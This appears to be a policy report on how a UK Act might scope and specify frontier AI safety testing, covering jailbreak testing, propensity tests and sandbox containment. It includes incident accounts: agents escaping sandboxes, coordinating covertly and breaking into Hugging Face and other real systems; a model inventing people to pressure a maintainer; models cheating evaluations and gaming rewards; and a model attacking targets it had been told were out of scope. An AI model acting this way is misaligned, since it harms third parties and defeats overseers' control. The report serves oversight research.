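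Setting the compute threshold low would greatly increase the amount of testing required. The EU uses a second, lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it, and another 126 that might be. By comparison, AISI tested about 30 models in its first two years.

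### Measured capability

The EU uses compute as a proxy for whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer whose model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP can try to show that the model is less capable than that, using benchmark results or forecasts of them. The burden of proof is on the developer, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't argue for an exemption on the grounds that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk.

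The Commission intends the meaning of "the most advanced models" to change as models improve, which keeps the number of covered models small. But a model that can help with a serious cyber-attack in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2028, when it may no longer count as one of the most advanced. Setting a fixed level of ability would keep such a model covered, but it would also cover more models each year as the same ability became cheaper.

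Alex Sobel's private member's bill is a British example of a fixed definition. It defines a superintelligent system partly by its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes it. That capability must also enable the system to cause serious damage to national security. The definition has no numerical threshold that a developer could check. It may suit a prohibition, but it would work badly as the trigger for a testing duty, because establishing that a model met it would probably require extensive testing.

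Any capability threshold has some of this circularity, because someone must test the model to find out whether the law requires a test. The obvious remedy is a short screening test for every model above a low compute threshold, followed by full testing for those that do well. This would probably catch most of the important models, but it would miss abilities that the screening did not look for. A developer that wanted to avoid full testing would also have a reason to put less effort into getting the best performance from its model.

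### Developer size

California also limits its heavier duties to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the increase among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

A revenue threshold is simple, and a regulator can usually check it from a company's accounts. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a rich parent company from avoiding the threshold by placing its model in a small subsidiary. But revenue measures whether a company can afford to comply. A new laboratory with billions from investors and no products on sale would escape the heavier duties, however capable its model was. So would a company whose revenue first passed the threshold in the year it released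 its model, because California's test uses the previous year's revenue.

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench member of the House of Lords, has proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to address a similar gap. The amendment, included in an August list from UK Parliament, would let AISI or the Information Commission (the data protection regulator) override what appears to be the bill's exemption for small firms if a firm's service posed a risk to public safety.

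### Designation

Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the factors the Commission must consider, beginning with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute. After six months, a developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only if it has new reasons.

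The UK's cyber bill takes a similar approach. In the Commons committee debate in February, the minister said it would let regulators designate suppliers as critical to their sectors (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). A testing Act could apply the same method to models.

Designation is the most flexible of the four criteria but does worst on California's questions. Companies can't know in advance whether officials will name them, so they have difficulty planning and a reason to lobby. Officials also can't require a test before release if they first learn of a model from its launch announcement.

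A designation power needs a duty to notify, with a trigger that developers can check for themselves before training. Compute is the best candidate for that trigger. A sensible British scheme would probably use a compute threshold to decide who must notify the government, and designation to bring in dangerous models below the threshold and exempt harmless ones above it. The minister would have to publish criteria and give public reasons for each decision, to limit ministerial discretion.

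### Derivatives, open weights, internal models and agents

The four criteria give different answers when a model does not fit the usual pattern of one company training it and selling access.

| Case | Training compute | Measured capability | Developer size | Designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fine-tuned derivative | Usually misses it | Catches it if someone tests the new version | Misses a small modifier | Works once officials hear of it |
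| An open-weight model on a British firm's servers | Covers the model, but its developer may be out of reach | Has the same problem, though anyone can test the model | May cover the developer and miss the host | Could name the host |
| A model in use only inside its developer | Covers it if the duty starts with training | Relies on the developer's own results | Covers a large developer | Needs notice from the developer |
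| An agent system built from several models | Counts each model separately | Catches it if testers run the whole system | Covers a large developer | Could name the system if the Act allowed it |

A derivative is a model made by modifying an existing one, often by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). Under the Commission's guidelines, the modifier becomes responsible for the new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances. For Kestrel, the threshold would be 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning Kestrel on ten million tokens could be enough to strip out its safeguards, but would take only about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the threshold. California's definition also leaves the modifier out, because it covers only someone who has personally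 used, or intends to use, 10²⁶ operations.

This is reasonable for the thousands of firms that adapt models for harmless purposes. But it means that only the original developer would have to test for stripped safeguards, and it would have to do so before releasing the weights.

An Act covering open-weight models would have to settle which company owes the duty. If a Chinese developer uploads a model and a British firm runs it for customers, the Commission's approach would make the Chinese company responsible. British officials could not easily enforce the duty against that company, and the British firm would owe none. An Act could instead put some duties on the first firm to offer the model commercially in Britain. That firm has the weights and could let a tester use them, but it could not explain how the developer trained the model, and its customers could download the same weights elsewhere.

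The EU has a partial version of this solution. If a developer has clearly barred others from using its model in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product there anyway takes on the developer's duties.

An unreleased model can matter as much as one on sale. AISI's November letter to the prime minister was about companies using AI to build their next models, which they can do without releasing anything. The AI Act's definition excludes models in research and development before they reach the market. The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap by treating a model as on the market if the company needs it internally to provide a product or service to others, or if its use affects people's rights. It is debatable whether a model used only to help build its successor would qualify. This question does not arise in California, where the definition covers a company once it starts training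 a frontier model. Large developers there must also assess the risks of internal use.

Agent systems are the hardest case for a compute threshold. In these systems, one or more models plan and carry out tasks, often by passing work to each other. If a developer merges the weights of three models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, their compute is added together under the guidelines, and the total of 1.8 × 10²⁵ exceeds the EU threshold. But if the models stay separate and cooperate, each remains below it. This gap matters in practice because, as Mondaq notes, OpenAI attributed the attack on Hugging Face to a combination of its models. A British Act could cover such cases by letting officials designate systems as well as models.

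### Foreign developers and UK law

Most of the developers that a British Act would target are foreign. Narayan said in October that much of the technology that will shape the economy, public services and national security "is being developed outside this country", ITPro reported. Smith wrote that the UK has no general-purpose model developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese ones. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the American company Alphabet owns it. A duty limited to British-owned companies would therefore exclude almost every frontier model.

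Parliament can pass laws about what foreign companies do, but it has to choose a connection with the UK that is strong enough to justify the duty and, if possible, gives the regulator a way to enforce it.

The broadest connection a law could require is having users in the country. The EU takes roughly this approach, since its duties apply to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, which gives officials a contact. Open-source developers are exempt from this requirement unless their model has systemic risk.

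An office in Britain is a narrower link but more useful for enforcement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind all sent representatives to a Commons committee in October, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). A company with staff in London has people to question and assets to lose. But an Act that relied on this link alone would give companies a reason to close their British offices. A local subsidiary also may not control when its parent releases a model.

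A third way to reach foreign developers is through their British customers. The cyber bill's power to designate critical suppliers could cover a foreign developer if, for example, an energy company uses its model, and Smith reads the government's October clause as covering AI companies anywhere in the world. The government has also proposed acting on the customer alone. MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026) reported that ministers could order providers of essential services to stop using technology from companies that pose a national security risk. Lord Holmes, a peer, described a related scheme that could make companies submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. These powers would work even if a developer ignored the British government, but they would only keep an untested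 model out of places such as power stations and would not get it tested.

A law could also apply to any model that causes serious harm in Britain, wherever its developer and users are. This link fits the danger best, because an attacker in another country can use an American model against a British hospital. But it is the hardest to apply before release, because no harm has happened yet. Sobel's May amendment to the cyber bill relied on a more physical connection. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that the amendment would give ministers emergency powers to shut down data centres or AI systems, and would make operators of data centres in the UK install equipment for the purpose. The government did not endorse the amendment, and equipment in British data centres couldn't shut down a model running in Texas.

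The Online Safety Act 2023 combines several of these links. It applies to a foreign service that has a significant number of UK users or treats the UK as a target market. It can also apply to a service that people in the UK can use, if there are reasonable grounds to believe its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can ask a court to order payment companies, advertisers or internet providers to cut off a service.

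The Online Safety Act has had mixed results abroad. Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for failing to answer its requests for information. The site's lawyer said it would not pay, and 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court. Aylo, the Cyprus-based company that owns Pornhub, introduced age checks for British visitors in July 2025, but in early 2026 it closed its sites to new British users. Other services blocked British visitors from the start.

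The Act seems to work best on companies with something to lose in Britain. The large American AI developers have paying customers and staff there, so they look more like Aylo than 4chan. A Chinese company that gives its weights away has much less at stake. Blocking British users also protects Britain less from a model than from a website. A harmful website largely stops harming British visitors once it blocks them, which achieves part of the regulator's aim. But if a developer blocks British users from an untested model, criminals elsewhere can still use it against Britain, while British defenders can't use it to protect the country.

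### The risk that developers withhold models

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report by the AI governance research centre GovAI, provides the best evidence on whether developers avoid regulated markets. It examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. The report tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law, and nine to other causes such as shortages of computing power. John Lidiard, a co-author, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers in the EU and UK should weigh the risk of such delays.

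Smith uses the 7 per cent figure to argue that regulatory friction already holds back British access to frontier models. The figure does show that companies will sometimes skip a market over legal risk. But the same study found that the UK never waited for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, although European programmers could use the model from the same day as Americans. Delays became rarer over time, and the companies did not delay or withhold any public release in either market in the first five months of 2026.

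The UK and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks heavier enforcement and slower guidance in the EU probably explain the difference. If so, a British testing duty with a clear scope and quick guidance might reduce access less than a milder but vaguer one.

This evidence does not settle what a testing duty would do. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but its data covered only the first ten months of the Act's duties on general-purpose models, before enforcement began. Data protection law also differs from a testing duty, because it can create legal problems with training data that are expensive to fix after training, while testing mostly takes time. The risk of withdrawal therefore seems real but modest for a duty that does not delay release, and larger for one that requires approval. It would be greatest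 for a model with few British customers, because the company would lose little by not offering it in the UK.

The American government may be a more serious obstacle to British access than British law. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to pull both its widely available Fable model and Mythos, which it had offered only to selected organisations, and suggests that American national security concerns may now be the greater barrier for Europe. A country that depends on another government's permission has less to lose from regulation if that government is going to restrict access anyway, but it also has more reason not to provoke that government.

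### Trade pressure from Washington

There is good evidence that the United States will use trade to oppose foreign technology rules. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he thought discriminated against American companies. That December his administration suspended a three-month-old technology agreement with Britain during a wider trade dispute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the federal government has also actively opposed attempts by American states to regulate frontier AI.

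Neither of those trade disputes was about a duty to test AI models, and Britain has not always given way to threats. It kept its digital services tax, which falls mainly on large American companies, under the trade deal it announced with the United States in May 2025. Even so, a testing duty would be an easy target, because almost every company it covered would be American and the Chinese developers would be the hardest to enforce it against.

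The choice of criterion could weaken the charge of discrimination a little. Ministers would find it easier to defend thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, figures the companies already have to calculate under California's law, than a list of companies chosen by the UK government. But those thresholds would not satisfy a US administration that objects to that law too.

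## What a safety test examines

An Act that covered Kestrel would still have to specify what its developer must test, because "safety testing" can mean four things. A dangerous capability test measures what the model can do for a user when its safeguards are off. A safeguards test measures how much effort it takes to get prohibited help from the model when its safeguards are on. A propensity test examines what the model does without anyone asking, including acting outside its instructions. A containment test checks whether the test environment confines the model's actions.

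A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. Kestrel might know enough biology to be dangerous and still refuse every request for that knowledge. The same model might break into a computer that nobody had told it to use while doing an ordinary programming job. If an Act required only "a safety evaluation", the developer could comply by testing only whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

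Most of the British evidence on all four comes from AISI. The institute said in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The Trends Report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, and does not identify the models or companies behind its results. Ministers said in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the report would be published regularly. AISI's online list of posts showed no second edition by 25 November 2026. The institute has instead published its 2026 results in separate posts, many of them about cyber-attacks.

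### Dangerous capability

The tester starts with a harm, such as a biological weapon, and works out what skills a person would need to cause it. The tester then writes tasks that call on those skills and has human experts attempt them, so that the model's score can be compared with theirs. The developer supplies the model, ideally without the filters and refusals that would mask its abilities. The model attempts each task several times, because it can solve a problem once and fail on the next try. People or other AI models mark the answers.

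The AI Security Institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 per cent on the biology set and 48 per cent on the chemistry set. Models overtook the biologists in early 2024. By late 2025 the best model's biology score was about 60 per cent higher than theirs, or roughly 61 per cent of the marks.

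Answering questions is different from doing laboratory work, so AISI also asked models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Other models graded the protocols from 1 to 10, where a score below 5 meant that an essential component was missing, and AISI checked some of them in a real laboratory. In a further study, non-experts tried to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one in five of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean just over half of the group using models did. This kind of capability result is the most useful for a legislator because it measures what the model adds to what people can already find. Such studies are slow and expensive because they need human volunteers.

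AISI's cyber tests range from short puzzles to simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, in which the model must carry out a long attack by itself. On tasks suited to someone starting a career in cyber security, models succeeded less than 9 per cent of the time in late 2023 and about half the time two years later. Models still did poorly on the ranges when AISI published the Trends Report, but they improved within months, as the results below show.

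| Simulated network | Model | Reported | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, a 7-step attack on industrial controls | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
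| Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The May figures come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The April figure is less well sourced. It comes from *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, a page by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. The Zero Energy counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and exclude one GPT-6 Astra run that an infrastructure fault cut short.

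Zero Energy differs from the earlier ranges because AISI did not plant a way in. AISI asked each model to obtain a particular administrator's credential in the simulated research network, gave it no hints, and counted a run as a success if the model supplied the right credential. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had automated defences but no security staff watching it, that one standard protection was off for technical reasons, and that a configuration error let the models start further inside than AISI had intended. The result is still strong evidence that the newest models can find their own route through a protected network. It doesn't show that they could beat a competent security team, and AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

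A capability score also depends on how much effort the tester makes. AISI spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model could reach a 25 per cent success rate on about 13 per cent of the computing budget it had needed before. A developer with a reason to want a low score could therefore make less effort in testing and report the result truthfully.

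A particular test named in the Act could soon be out of date. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but Astra did. If an Act passed that summer had named Zero Energy, the test would have been out of date before Christmas. The answers to a published test may also have been in a model's training data. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, and then built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws because of this concern.

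The choice of tasks matters just as much. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the private testing company Irregular gave the model security objectives on real software and hardware, and the model left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved. Taken alone, that result makes the model look much weaker than AISI's result does.

A definite duty would therefore specify the harms to test for, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. It would require testing with the safeguards off, on tasks the model is unlikely to have seen. It would also set a minimum effort, including the tools the model gets and how long it may run. Running the test need not be expensive. At the median price of $168 a run that Help Net Security gives for GPT-6.2 Astra, twelve attempts at Zero Energy cost about $2,000. Building a test that is hard enough costs far more. Secondary legislation or guidance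 could update the list of tests as old ones stopped being useful.

In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer in a way the tester didn't intend may get credit for a skill it lacks, so the duty should require someone to examine the records of the runs as well as the scores.

### Safeguards

Safeguards are measures to stop users from getting dangerous help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and many also run classifiers, separate programs that scan conversations and block harmful ones. To test these safeguards, experts pose as attackers and look for a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to answer what it should refuse. The tester sets a list of prohibited requests, then records how long the experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across the list.

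AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. It counts a jailbreak as successful only if the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. AISI also tested protections against biological misuse on two models released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes and an already public method to jailbreak the first, but more than seven hours and a new method to jailbreak the second. The government presented this as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

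The two systems compared come from a field where safeguards are uneven. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent models, and most models were easier to break on subjects other than biology. More capable models did not reliably have better safeguards. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a standard capability test explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well it resisted attack. Resistance depended on how much work the developer had put into the model's defences.

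Hours of expert time are a natural unit for a legal standard because they reflect the work an attacker must do, but the number of hours needed can fall as attack tools improve. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool is available, a safeguard that took an expert seven hours to defeat may take a novice much less time. An Act that used this unit would therefore also have to specify the attacker's skill, tools and computing power.

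A statutory test would also have to name the system being tested. A capability test needs the bare model, but safeguards are part of a particular service and have to be tested there. If Kestrel's developer sells access directly and also lets a cloud company resell the model without one of the classifiers, a result for the first service doesn't show how the second would perform. Because companies change their classifiers after release, the result applies only to the version tested, on the date of the test.

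For open-weight models, testers have to assume that users will remove the refusals and turn off any classifiers. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI assessed this for open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further. The relevant measurement for such a model is how much extra training restores the missing ability.

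### Propensity

Finding that a model has a dangerous ability does not show that it will use that ability unprompted. AISI has, for example, tested models for self-replication, the ability to copy themselves to other computers, using 11 simplified tasks such as buying computing power. The best model's success rate rose from under 5 per cent in early 2023 to over 60 per cent by summer 2025, but AISI had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. In December 2025 the government said that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

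To test propensity, a tester gives the model a legitimate job and an opportunity to do something it shouldn't. The tester writes down what the model may and may not access or change, lets it work unaided, and repeats the test many times. People or software then review the records and count the runs in which the model broke these limits. The hard part is making the situation realistic enough to be informative while keeping everyone outside it safe.

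AISI's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra followed this pattern. The model worked on a security exercise in a sealed simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at the exercise. AISI counted the runs in which the model carried out a complete supply-chain attack against simulated targets outside the exercise. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker corrupts software that others rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports rates of 29.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

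AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. The model still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. In many runs it had asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The older models never asked. A scorer could reasonably rate asking first and then attacking as better than attacking without asking, or as just as bad.

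OpenAI's own tests ranked the two newest of these models in the opposite order. OpenAI reported that in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take unauthorised and potentially destructive actions. In another OpenAI test, quoted in the security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. These findings do not contradict AISI's, because the tests used different situations. Under an Act, Astra could therefore have looked like a clear improvement on its predecessor, Sol, or nearly five times worse, depending on whether the developer or the state chose the situations.

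For this reason, propensity is the hardest of the four to turn into a definite duty. An Act could list the conduct that counts, such as attacking systems outside the task, deceiving people or evading monitoring, and require the developer to report the instructions and safeguards in force alongside every rate. But no list of situations can be complete. AISI based its September test partly on failures in earlier incidents, and called detecting new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question". A September amendment to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Models may also behave differently when they detect that a situation is artificial, which affects how far any propensity result can be relied on.

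### Containment

The other tests are safe only if the model cannot escape the test environment. Testers normally run a model in a sandbox, a computer system meant to be sealed off from everything else. To check the sandbox, they can place a target outside it, tell the model to reach the target, and record whether it succeeds. In March 2026 AISI released what it described as the first benchmark for systematically measuring whether AI agents can break out of sandboxes.

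A sandbox can also leak information to an agent that never escapes it. The following month AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Although AISI had taken precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Testers who give a sandboxed model internet access still have to specify what it may do with that access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test in July in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, across 10 of 122 runs. AISI did not class this as an escape, because it had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools. The authorised targets were the simulated networks, and the instructions named several systems as out of bounds. But according to OpenAI, whose model took two of the actions, nobody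 had told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet.

A containment duty would have to define that boundary in terms of actions and targets, and require the tester to enforce it technically and state it in the model's instructions. It should also require live monitoring by someone able to stop the run. AISI noticed the July activity only through its general security monitoring. It has since committed to building live monitoring for each evaluation and to justifying internet access case by case. AISI ran Zero Energy offline, and CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that it monitored the models separately to keep them within the test. Even there, the configuration error gave the models more access to the simulated network than AISI had planned.

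Kestrel's developer can influence whether the model tries to escape, but the strength of the sandbox depends on whoever runs the test. Unlike the other duties, the containment duty would therefore need to apply to outside evaluators and AISI as well as to developers under an Act.

### Discrimination, privacy and harm to children

A model could do well on all four and still treat people unfairly. In October 2025 the physician and broadcaster Kevin Fong gave several examples to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), in evidence that witnesses had not yet had the chance to correct. A language model falsely told a Norwegian man that he had murdered two of his children, but got his home town right. An image tool would not enhance photographs of a Paralympian born without part of one arm unless it added the missing limb. An American eating disorders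 charity's chatbot advised patients to restrict calories.

Sexual images made without consent are another such harm. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) describes them as increasingly common and cites a study in which 19 of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialised in simulating the undressing of women.

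AISI does some work on harm to individuals. It has worked on child abuse images, run trials of how models persuade people, and studied emotional dependence. A third of the 2,028 people it surveyed in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year. Discrimination is more clearly missing from its work. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the committee that references to algorithmic bias had been dropped from AISI's stated agenda when its focus narrowed from safety to security.

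It is disputed whether a developer could test for such harms before anyone has decided how to use the model. Birtwistle argued that a large model's tendency to discriminate spreads into everything that others build on it. The organisations that deploy those products cannot audit the model and may lack the technical understanding to try. On this view, the developer has to look for the problem because nobody who builds on the model or deploys it later can.

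In *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to the Call for Evidence*, submitted to the same inquiry, Jorgensen, Paul and Oswald (2025), who study AI in policing, raised the opposite difficulty. They pointed out that accuracy and bias are often specific to a field, which can make testing a general model "extremely challenging". They wanted ongoing technical evaluation in the setting where an organisation uses the system.

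An invented example shows why both have a point. Suppose an employer has Kestrel score CVs, and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. A tester submits identical CVs with only the names changed and finds that Kestrel gives one group of names 2 points less on average. If half of the favoured group reaches the employer's pass mark, 42 per cent of the other group does. If only the top 1 per cent of the favoured group reaches it, about 0.58 per cent of the other group does, so their chances are little more than half as good. The model's bias is the same in both cases, but the harm depends on a pass mark that the developer never sees. A different prompt might also narrow or widen the 2-point gap.

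The tester found the gap without knowing the pass mark. An employer with technical staff could run the same check, but thousands of small firms will not, and one test by the developer would give them all a warning. Jorgensen, Paul and Oswald are right that this test could not certify Kestrel as fair, but it could reveal a problem worth investigating.

Testers don't know how a model will eventually be used, whether they are examining its safety or its effects on rights. AISI does not know who will ask Kestrel about viruses, and the government says that the Trends Report is not an assessment of real-world risk. The important difference is that legislators can treat substantial help with a biological weapon as unacceptable whoever receives it, but can't treat every difference in how a model responds to men and women as unacceptable, because some differences are correct, for instance in medical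 advice.

A few rights-related harms resemble the weapons case. A sexual image of a child is illegal whatever product generates it, and section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act already covers testing models for such images. Tests can also check in advance for false accusations against named private individuals and for disclosure of personal data from training, though no test could try every name. In 2025 AISI took part in an international exercise that tested agents for leaks of sensitive information. AISI's RealityTest benchmark, released in June 2026, checks in five languages whether a system discloses that it is an AI when a user asks. An Act could name such tests, as it would name tests for cyber-attack.

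A model-level duty on discrimination could sensibly require, at most, that the developer run specified comparisons and give the results to the companies that build on the model. The finished application would still have to be evaluated. Jorgensen and colleagues argue against letting a police force rely on a general test result as proof that its own use of the model is fair. They also ask for general rules on AI alongside those for each field, so their argument does not rule out putting duties on developers.

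## When a test would be due

In the most serious incidents of 2026, models attacked outsiders while running on their developers' or testers' computers. Most people who argue publicly about AI testing, however, assume that it should happen before release, and the Finnish-led declaration that Darren Jones wanted Britain to sign calls for the same timing. Release is the obvious deadline because that is when the public gets access to the model.

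### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It intended the agents to work in separate sandboxes with no direct route to the internet. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI traced the trouble back to 8 May, when an agent in a training run had a task it could not complete without the internet and tried to break through the service that supplied agents with software packages. The attempt failed, but other agents then used the service to leave each other notes, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. An internal team saw part of this around then.

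On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cyber evaluation but advised that the run could continue. The agents overloaded the service on 4 July, so OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found, and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents found another way out the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

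METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could redact non-public information. The investigators also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI tools they called "often-unreliable".

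OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model broke into the real systems of three organisations. Irregular, the outside testing company, had built the test environment. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In September Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

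In July, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range with an old one. The models took 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

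| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the runs | Measuring cyber ability | Measuring cyber ability | Comparing two cyber ranges |
| Models involved | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | An early Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got round the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
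| Time from attack to detection | 8 days | Up to about 7 months | About 3 days |

A duty triggered only by public release would have done little about any of this. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the duty would never have applied to it. OpenAI at first called the model pre-release, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A legal duty should not depend on a company's plans for a model, which can change at any time.

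Other models in the table did reach customers, and a release duty would have covered them. But the runs that went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic were tests of the kind such a duty would require, so more testing under the same conditions would have created more opportunities for the same failure.

### What a test could mean at each stage

Before a large training run, there is no model to test. An Act could still require the developer to notify officials, forecast what the model will be able to do, and check the tasks and sandboxes it will use for training. Checking the tasks may matter most. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10 per cent of those in use. Some tasks were broken, and others rewarded cheating. To see what such faults do, Anthropic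 trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

During training, the developer can test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. OpenAI found only afterwards that agents had probed their surroundings more and more over one of the training runs behind its research model. In February, Anthropic noticed a similar problem during training, when Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards. It discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. A statutory duty could set the interval between tests by the amount of computation used. If Kestrel's developer had to test after every tenth of the planned computation, it would test about every two days during its three-week training run. The interval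 should probably be shorter during reinforcement learning, when the model practises using tools. A power to halt training after a bad result would be a separate and much stronger measure.

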